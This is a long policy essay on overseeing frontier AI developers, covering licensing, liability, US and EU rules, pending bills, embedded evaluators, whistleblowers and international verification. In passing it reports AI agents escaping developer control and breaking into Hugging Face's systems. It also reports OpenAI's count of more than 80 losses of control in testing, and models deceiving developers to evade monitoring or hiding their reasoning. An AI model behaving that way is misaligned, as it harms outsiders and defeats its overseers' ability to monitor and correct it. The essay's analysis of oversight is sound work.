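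When evidence is weak, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose nobody can tell whether a model's chance of causing a disaster is 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000. Licensing normally requires the developer to prove that the model is safe, so the project would have to wait. A power to suspend normally requires the government to prove that the model is dangerous, so the project would go ahead. Who has the burden matters more as models become harder to monitor, because both sides will have less evidence.

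A developer cannot prove that nothing will ever go wrong, so a law requiring such proof would amount to a ban. Lawmakers therefore have to state what level of risk is acceptable. If they don't, each official will have to decide alone, probably under pressure.

### Liability after the harm

Liability lets a developer go ahead but makes it pay for any harm afterwards. Officials do not have to predict which model will be dangerous, and liability can cover kinds of harm that no regulator thought of. It also gives the people who know most about the model a financial reason to take more care.

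The threat of lawsuits is too weak a deterrent for the largest disasters. Suppose a company with $500 billion in assets is considering a project with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the company can't pay more than it owns, so its expected payment is only $5 billion, a tenth of the expected damage. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, though insurers have limited money too. If people permanently lost control of an AI system, there might be no working courts in which to sue.

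Liability works better as an addition to licensing than as a replacement. Lawmakers who combine them have to decide whether to include a safe harbour, which protects a company from being sued if it followed the rules. A safe harbour encourages compliance and gives companies certainty, but it also gives a company less reason to deal with a danger it knows about that the rules miss. In its review of a policy blueprint for frontier AI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) considers that liability for severe harms, without a blanket safe harbour, is what would give a developer's other duties consequences. It also calls this liability the hardest part to define, because the blueprint states it only as a single principle.

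### The EU AI Act

The EU does not require a licence to train or release a general-purpose model, but its AI Act gives developers of models with systemic risk four main duties. They must: test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its hardware from attack.

These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Through its AI Office, it can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and ask for access to the source code. It can also restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market, recall it, or require the developer to reduce a risk. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

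An order to withdraw a model is like suspending a licence, except that the developer did not have to apply for one. The Commission must first find a problem, often after the model is released. These powers are four months old, so it is too early to judge whether the Commission would use the strongest ones against a large American company.

The Act is also tied to the European market. It can bind a Californian company that sells its model in France, because the company wants European customers. It has much less power over a model that the company keeps in California for its own research, and the company could withdraw from Europe and still run the model elsewhere.

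### How Washington withdrew two models in June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It proposed a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that the administration would have needed authority from an existing statute or a new law to make the system compulsory. It expected the courts to immediately block any attempt to do so without that authority.

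Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls, which rest on existing law, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes a federal ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. A company cannot easily check every user's nationality, which is probably why Americans lost access too. Both models returned on 1 July.

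Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) recounts that for two weeks it was unclear whether the government had singled Anthropic out. Then, on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small number of organisations vetted by the government. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the release under pressure from the administration and said such a process should not become the long-term default.

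Several analysts concluded that the United States now had a de facto licensing system for AI models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October, uses the term in its title. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the administration's framework "voluntary" in name only, and says it was reportedly completed in early August but not published. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. A developer therefore faces a decision and possible suspension, as in ordinary licensing, but the public cannot see what evidence the developer must provide or what standard applies.

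The June episode shows that the US government can quickly cut off public access to a finished commercial model. The government needed no new law, and Anthropic complied. This supports the premise that a large state is stronger than an AI company, at least when the company's offices, staff and customers are within the state's jurisdiction.

The episode is much weaker evidence that the government could stop a dangerous project. Anthropic had already announced the models, so officials did not have to discover them. The weights must have survived, because the models came back on 1 July. The episode did not test whether the government could halt a training run or keep a company from using a model in its own research. It also did not involve a developer that hid its work, moved abroad or fought the order to the end in court.

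The withdrawal also doesn't show that the government can tell which models are dangerous. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, another Washington think tank, attributes the withdrawal to security fears. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspects instead that it was part of the administration's feud with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, and calls the result arbitrary licensing after the fact.

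### Three bills and Amodei's plan

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has published his own principles for a law. The table covers the FRONTIER Act as its sponsor revised it in November.

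| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Amodei's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status on 5 December | Introduced in July, under revision | Announced 3 December | Discussion draft | Essay of 30 November |
| Rule before release | Assessment and disclosure, no approval | Government approval | Must meet government safety standards | Mandatory tests |
| Who tests or assesses | Licensed private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside companies | Government or licensed private testers |
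| Power to stop a model | Emergency orders | Refusal of approval | Commerce Secretary can block release | Regulators can block training, internal use or release |
| Limits on the pace of development | None | None | Regulator can set them | Waiting period and capability thresholds |
| Stronger state laws | Survive | Survive | Survive | Survive |

#### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act relies on private verifiers for routine oversight and reserves government orders for emergencies. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the July version. Large developers would write and publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit. The very largest would also hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce, to judge continuously whether they were keeping catastrophic risk acceptably low. If the verifier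 concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary.

The Secretary could then suspend or restrict development, internal use or release. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only after a new finding. The developer could demand a prompt hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. The penalty for disobeying could reach $10 million per violation per day, slightly more than the $9.1 million a day that the smallest developer in the top tier must be spending on AI. Deliberate violations would be crimes.

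These safeguards protect a company from an arbitrary order, but they require the government to prove an emergency. The word "imminent" may also not yet cover a model that is likely to become uncontrollable after another six months of development. Under the July text, federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure. That would probably have prevented the Commerce Department from using export controls for that purpose.

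The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has a weak definition of acceptable risk. Developers must reduce risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, so someone who expects AI to cure most diseases could accept a very high chance of disaster. The bill also lets the Under Secretary raise the compute threshold but not lower it, although algorithmic progress is a reason to lower it.

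The verifiers would have an incentive to do good work because the Under Secretary would have to revoke their licence if models they had assessed turned out not to be acceptably safe. A verifier could defend itself by showing that it had found the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But the developer would still choose and hire its verifier.

#### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

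Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to ordinary licensing, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect make the Trump administration's current approach official. Requiring approval for release puts the burden on the developer, but it doesn't cover the period before release when only the company's staff can use the model.

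Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators working inside the companies would test models before internal use as well as before release. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills, and the first to deal directly with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. The Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast capabilities grow or what goes into a project. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it forbid fully automated AI research.

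The bill would hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions against outsiders. Under it, Hugging Face could probably have sought damages from OpenAI without having to show that anyone meant the models to break in.

The bill's greatest weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If it became law in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, within the period when Demis Hassabis expects AGI to arrive.

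#### Amodei's five principles

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei starts from the view that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises five proposals, which would apply only to frontier companies:

- They would assess risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and again at release.
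- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security.
- Every frontier company would admit independent evaluators.
- After building a much more capable model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety research could continue during it.
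- Regulators could block a model above a given level of capability unless its safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to limits on compute but gives no values for the thresholds.

The waiting period would matter most if AI greatly shortened the time between models. Suppose a laboratory could build a new generation every 60 days, or about six a year. A wait of 60 to 90 days after each one would reduce that to two or three a year. If each generation took a year to build, the same wait would have little effect. Inspectors would also have to separate safety research from work on capabilities, but much research on making a model more reliable is both.

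Mynavi News reports in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) that Anthropic will keep a new frontier model out of research on its successor's capabilities for 14 days after training ends. The company has also delayed pre-training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. According to Diario TI, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, presents such steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. He says self-regulation is not enough because a single company that breaks the rules could endanger the public. He also wants companies to remain liable for carelessness even when they have followed the rules.

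A company's principles can be stronger than the law it asks for. In October, *Politico* published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder than it is now to prevent a dangerous release. Amodei's essay goes further than Hashim's judgement of the bill would suggest, but its principles aren't legally binding unless a legislature enacts them.

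Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Other critics think the plan itself is too weak. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that careful management can make the risk acceptable and considers even Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Rep. Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

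Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on building or using superintelligence. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes a definition of superintelligence that includes systems able to "match or exceed human cognitive performance". That is closer to what most people call AGI, so the ban would have the same definition problem as any law triggered by AGI. The more modest AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would require developers to maintain ways to shut down their systems.

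#### What Congress is likely to do

None of the three main bills is close to becoming law. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill then had three sponsors from each party. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan changed it in November so that stronger state laws would survive, but had not released the full text by the end of that month. Jay Obernolte, the bill's original Republican co-leader, has not formally backed the revision. Targeted News Service carried the release of the SAFE AI Act's draft text on 2 December, and Schiff announced the MONITOR Act the next day. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

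Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, by Lau and colleagues' count. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so with 56 seats Democrats would need at least four Republican votes. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. A strong licensing law therefore probably needs either the president's consent or another serious incident.

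For now, voluntary commitments take the place of binding rules. In September, Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and other industry leaders signed an accord with Trump that relies largely on voluntary steps, such as safety checks by internal and external auditors, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

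### How licensing fails, and the signs of it

The most serious failure in a licensing system is to require approval only after the dangerous step. This is probably happening if officials learn about a new capability from an incident report, or if the worst incidents involve models that had never come up for approval. Exempting internal use creates the same problem and gives a company a reason to delay release while its staff or AI systems keep using the model. A widening gap between a company's best internal model and the best one it sells would be a warning sign.

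An authority can also lack the staff to judge what developers submit. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that an approval rule can constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It adds that, because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors. If five laboratories each submitted six models a year, and each assessment took ten specialists six weeks, about 40 specialists could do the work, but AI companies want to hire the same people. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July bill creates its regulator in a single line of the definitions but requires it to write several complex sets of rules. Signs of a weak authority include decisions that repeat the developer's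 own test results, a growing backlog and a lack of any refusals.

Developers may move work to a country with looser rules. New training sites abroad, or key staff moving to a foreign subsidiary, would be early signs of this. A government can respond by requiring a licence to sell in its market or use chips it controls, but neither requirement affects a foreign laboratory that has its own chips and doesn't want to sell there. RANE warns that restrictions could also slow down American developers who stay, allowing Chinese rivals to win their customers.

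Informal pressure is the failure already visible in the United States. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes the government intervening case by case without clear rules. The one real advantage of this approach is speed. The government acted against Anthropic ten days after the executive order, whereas most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to start. But a company cannot prepare evidence for a standard it has not seen, and a court cannot easily check whether officials treated two similar models alike. The signs of informal pressure are that officials give no written reasons for their decisions, and that companies change their plans after a telephone call but cannot name the rule they would have broken.

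## Seeing inside AI companies

A developer knows far more about its own project than the authority that has to approve it. The authority depends on people inside the company to learn how capable a new model is or what went wrong last week, and some of them don't want to share that information.

| What an overseer needs to learn | Who can supply it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Planned training runs | The company, in advance notices | Chip and electricity records |
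| Internal use of unreleased models | The company, in regular risk summaries | Inspectors who can read usage logs |
| Capabilities | The company's own testers | Outside testers with equal access |
| Incidents | The company, in incident reports | Employees, victims and monitoring logs |
| Security of the weights | The company's security staff | Hired attackers who try to steal them |
| Share of AI research done by AI | Project records and staff surveys | Inspectors who can interview researchers |

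The share of research done by AI is probably the hardest to measure. It matters because, as Barnett points out, a model that can automate AI research could drive rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone. If AI does a share f of the work almost instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. That is twice as fast at 50%, ten times at 90% and a hundred times at 99%. An overseer who knows only that AI does "most" of the work therefore can't tell whether research is going about twice as fast or a hundred times as fast.

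The formula ignores time spent waiting for experiments to run. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of compute slows frontier research. The evidence that would settle such questions is mostly private. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's claims about automated research relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, evidence that only someone with access to the company's records can check.

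### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, makes companies report on themselves. The text reproduced by AGORA gives large frontier developers these main duties:

- Publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. If the company changes it materially, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.
- Publish a report with each new model, summarising the risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played in them.
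- Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.
- Report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

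Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that barely meets the law's $500 million revenue threshold. The law does not require advance notice of a training run. The public will see little of what the state receives, because incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The state will publish anonymised totals from January 2027. Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

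The law's first big test was the break-in at Hugging Face, which it did not cover. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state considered the incident below the reporting threshold. The law's definitions help explain why. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, and a "catastrophic" risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, that can count without any injury, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The law therefore mostly excludes near misses, the incidents from which a regulator could learn with the least harm.

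The subpoena, an older legal power, seems to have produced more information. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, served one on OpenAI in October 2026 and sued the company on 16 November. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint states that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure is OpenAI's own count of incidents, not a count of confirmed attacks on outsiders. The suit makes two claims, one under the state's unfair competition law and one for public nuisance.

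Bonta still argues that nobody knows the full extent of the violations because OpenAI has not been transparent, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has found, and that the company has investigated openly. No court has ruled on the allegations.

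Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted part of this trouble. The group objected that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defends the law as a first step meant to generate evidence for later policy, and adds that California needs to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure it hears about serious incidents. So far, the law relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they do. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that even OpenAI asked in August for an amendment requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing.

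New York's RAISE Act is not in force yet, so it is untested in practice. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to Morrison Foerster, these figures were originally $10 million and $30 million.

New York has also given its financial regulator broad powers to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Those powers may matter more than the fines, because the regulator can respond to gaps in the rules without waiting for the legislature. Illinois has the first American law to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

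Any of these laws could easily be extended to require several employees to vouch for each report. Scher suggests five or more signatories from different divisions, and cites the American law that makes chief executives certify financial reports under threat of criminal penalties. A manager who wanted to lie would then need several colleagues to sign the false report. Scher accepts that this would not stop a highly competent cheater.

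### Inspectors with a desk in the building

As Scher describes, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed full-time resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978 to observe daily operations and check compliance, rather than relying on what plants report. NRC rules require plants to give inspectors office space and the same immediate access as regular employees, and forbid staff to announce an inspector's arrival. The agency moves inspectors on after some years so that they do not grow too close to the people they watch. Plant owners pay most of the agency's costs through compulsory fees, but they cannot choose or dismiss inspectors.

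Resident inspectors can still miss problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Resident inspectors had been on site while the damage grew. Inspectors at an AI company would have a harder job, because engineers know fairly well what a safe reactor looks like, but nobody has an equivalent standard for a frontier model.

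Until recently, outsiders had much less access to AI companies. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that external evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

Anthropic changed its terms on 15 October 2026. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks, and compares the arrangement to the examiners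 regulators station in large banks. Anthropic's other evaluators work under tighter terms. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, for example, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors, whose terms Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has six weeks to examine the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

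| | NRC resident inspectors | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Federal law | Voluntary agreement | Voluntary agreements |
| Who picks the inspectors | The agency | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Scope | The whole plant | Risks, incidents and practices, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | An agreed topic for each |
| Publication | The agency decides | No company veto | Allowed within agreed limits |
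| Redaction | The agency decides | Anthropic can require narrow cuts, which METR can dispute in public | OpenAI can request cuts to confidential material |
| Who can end it | The government | Anthropic, since no law requires it | OpenAI, since no law requires it |

Under OpenAI's publication terms, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Transluce cannot make public its results on models that exist only inside the company, which are the models outsiders know least about.

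Anthropic's terms are better, but excluding model architecture leaves a real gap. A new design could let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which would make the model harder to monitor. METR might have to infer the change from the model's behaviour.

Inspectors' independence depends less on who pays them than on who can choose and dismiss them. METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its list of updates, so it can probably risk falling out with a laboratory. Goodfire is in a more awkward position. Mowshowitz describes its role as close to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, an offer Goodfire reportedly turned down. One remedy is to follow the nuclear model, in which companies pay a compulsory fee and a public body selects the inspectors.

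Companies reasonably worry about security, since each outsider with access to their systems gives attackers another way in. METR disclosed that attackers had earlier in the year stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Government inspectors would have to meet the same security standards as a company's own staff.

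### Whistleblowers

Employees may already know where an inspector should look. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and inform directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

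The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another role who discovers a hidden training run must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking but may not cover reports of dangerous activity that is legal. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing who qualifies.

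Protection also depends on whom the employee tells. SB 53 covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power over the problem. It does not mention private evaluators such as METR, although they are now the outsiders employees are most likely to meet.

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He says the only reason OpenAI gave was how he had communicated with METR, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups, and denies sharing company secrets. OpenAI says all three broke clear policies on sensitive information and denies that it fired anyone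 for raising safety concerns, as KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Even if OpenAI is right, employees who saw three colleagues lose their jobs after working with an evaluator will probably be more careful about what they tell the next evaluator.

Rewards can offset some of that fear. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and Scher reports that it has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. At the same percentages, the maximum SB 53 penalty of $1 million would yield a reward of $100,000 to $300,000, which is little to a researcher with millions of dollars in company shares. A European fine of 3% of turnover on a company with $50 billion in turnover would yield $150 million to $450 million.

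If the reward is a share of the fine, someone who reports a danger before anyone has broken a rule also gets nothing, because there is no fine. In those cases, a government could pay a fixed sum for warnings that a panel including technical experts judges to be accurate and important. It would need to guard against exaggeration, which the securities programme limits by paying only after a successful case.

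### Staff who organise, and staff who leave

Employees can also act together. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In a post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Wang later counted 1,386 signatories and guessed that they made up 8% to 10% of all frontier laboratory employees. That is a large share for a public letter aimed at the signatories' own industry, but a laboratory could keep training models even if all of them went on strike.

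Some people left instead. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. KJZZ reports that the Hugging Face break-in contributed to the decision and that the resignation drew lawmakers' attention. Digital Market Reports wrote that by early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

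The case for leaving is that skilled people are scarce, so each departure slows the work a little, and that employing a well-known safety researcher makes a company look more responsible than it may be. A person who leaves can also speak more freely, though sometimes at a financial cost. When Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024, he gave up shares so that he could criticise it, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

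The case for staying at an AI company is that someone has to do the safety work and notice when things go wrong. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed had helped outsiders investigate the Hugging Face break-in, which would have been harder without people like them inside the company. If only cautious employees leave, the remaining staff will be less cautious on average. Employees who stay can also keep informing the public, whereas a resignation does so only once.

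Employees who can see important evidence and have a safe way to pass it on seem to do more to keep AI developers under control by staying at the company than by leaving. The case for staying is much weaker for someone whose warnings managers ignore. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence, left in 2024 saying that the team had struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total.

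### Can companies restrain themselves?

AI companies can rewrite the promises in their safety frameworks. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety measures by the time its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without fully defining the fourth. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the promise, and that its current policy did define the capabilities that would trigger the fourth level. The original commitment had also included detailed warning signs, which the newer policy lacked.

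Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. Some revision is reasonable in a fast-moving field, but a company that can change its own limits is not bound by them when it most wants to go ahead. SB 53 requires a company to follow its published framework and explain changes to it, but does not require the framework to be good.

Standards also vary widely between companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Restraint at the highest-graded company does little to reduce the risk from companies with lower standards.

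OpenAI's nonprofit board was supposed to be a stronger check. It had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, and in November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman. According to Transformer, later reporting suggested that the board acted because Altman had allegedly misled its members. About 95% of the staff then signed a letter demanding that the board resign and bring Altman back, and he returned within days. The board's legal power was limited in practice because the staff could leave and take most of the company's value with them.

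After the crisis, OpenAI lost many of its internal critics. In March 2024 Altman rejoined the board after an investigation found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". By May, eight people known for their concern about safety had left, and OpenAI closed Leike's team and spread its work across the company. The next month a group of current and former employees wrote that special corporate structures were not enough to overcome the financial incentives to avoid oversight, as NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* recounts. The crisis suggests that a board needs allies outside the company, such as a regulator who can enforce its decision, to stop a project that the staff and investors want. But this is only one case, and a board that explained itself better might have won.

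### When oversight is only nominal

Oversight can exist on paper and still tell an authority very little. Several signs are visible from outside:

- **The company decides whom inspectors may meet.** Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the four assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.
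- **Nobody checks whether the company keeps its own promises.** Mowshowitz notes that none of OpenAI's four assessments covers this.
- **Victims find the incidents.** Hugging Face announced that it had detected the intrusion into its own systems. If outsiders keep discovering what inspectors missed, the inspectors are looking in the wrong place or cannot see enough.
- **Rules change just before they would bind.** A framework revised a week before a release deserves more suspicion than one revised on a fixed date.

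An authority can also estimate how many incidents it is missing by comparing two sources, much as ecologists estimate fish populations by marking and recatching fish. Suppose a company reports 50 incidents in a year, inspectors independently find 40, and 20 appear on both lists. The inspectors found 40% of the incidents the company reported. If the 40 incidents they found were also 40% of all incidents, the total was about 100. The two lists together contain 70, so about 30 went unrecorded. The true number would be higher if the company hid the same incidents from its reports and from the inspectors. If the lists match exactly year after year, the inspectors are probably working from the company's list.

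## Checking that other countries keep to the limits

The US government could inspect every American laboratory and still not know about a training run in Beijing or Abu Dhabi. A country that controlled its own developers perfectly could still be harmed by a dangerous system built abroad, and it would probably fall behind in AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

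Barnett argues that economic and military pressure would push a country that holds back alone to resume development, so almost any lasting restraint requires states to check on each other. Military data centres are the hardest case, because a government may keep foreign inspectors out even if nothing forbidden is happening inside.

Checks could be useful even before there is a treaty. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that an American effort to win such a race could provoke one. If they are right, better information about what each side is doing might stop both from preparing against a project the other doesn't have.

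### An ordinary day at an international monitor

No agency does this work yet. The most detailed account of what it would involve is by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper. They look at rules on large-scale AI, meaning work that keeps thousands of chips busy for months. To be confident that a country is complying with such rules, a monitor has to establish four things:

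- The country's declared AI work happened as described.
- That work obeys the rules.
- The declared data centres are not doing other large-scale work as well.
- The country has no large undeclared data centres.

On an ordinary day, the monitor's staff would do the following:

1. **Receive declarations.** Owners report where their chips are, and users report what they ran on them, including the code, the data and the resulting model. These are a company's most valuable secrets, so they would go into secure computers that release only the result of a check.
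2. **Count chips.** Inspectors don't have to read every serial number. If 1% of a site's chips have gone missing, a random check of 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one gap.
3. **Inspect sites.** They examine seals and camera recordings and compare the building with its plans. Nuclear inspectors also visit during construction, to make sure that nobody is adding a hidden room.
4. **Check workloads.** Analysts compare what the chips appear to have done with what the users declared.
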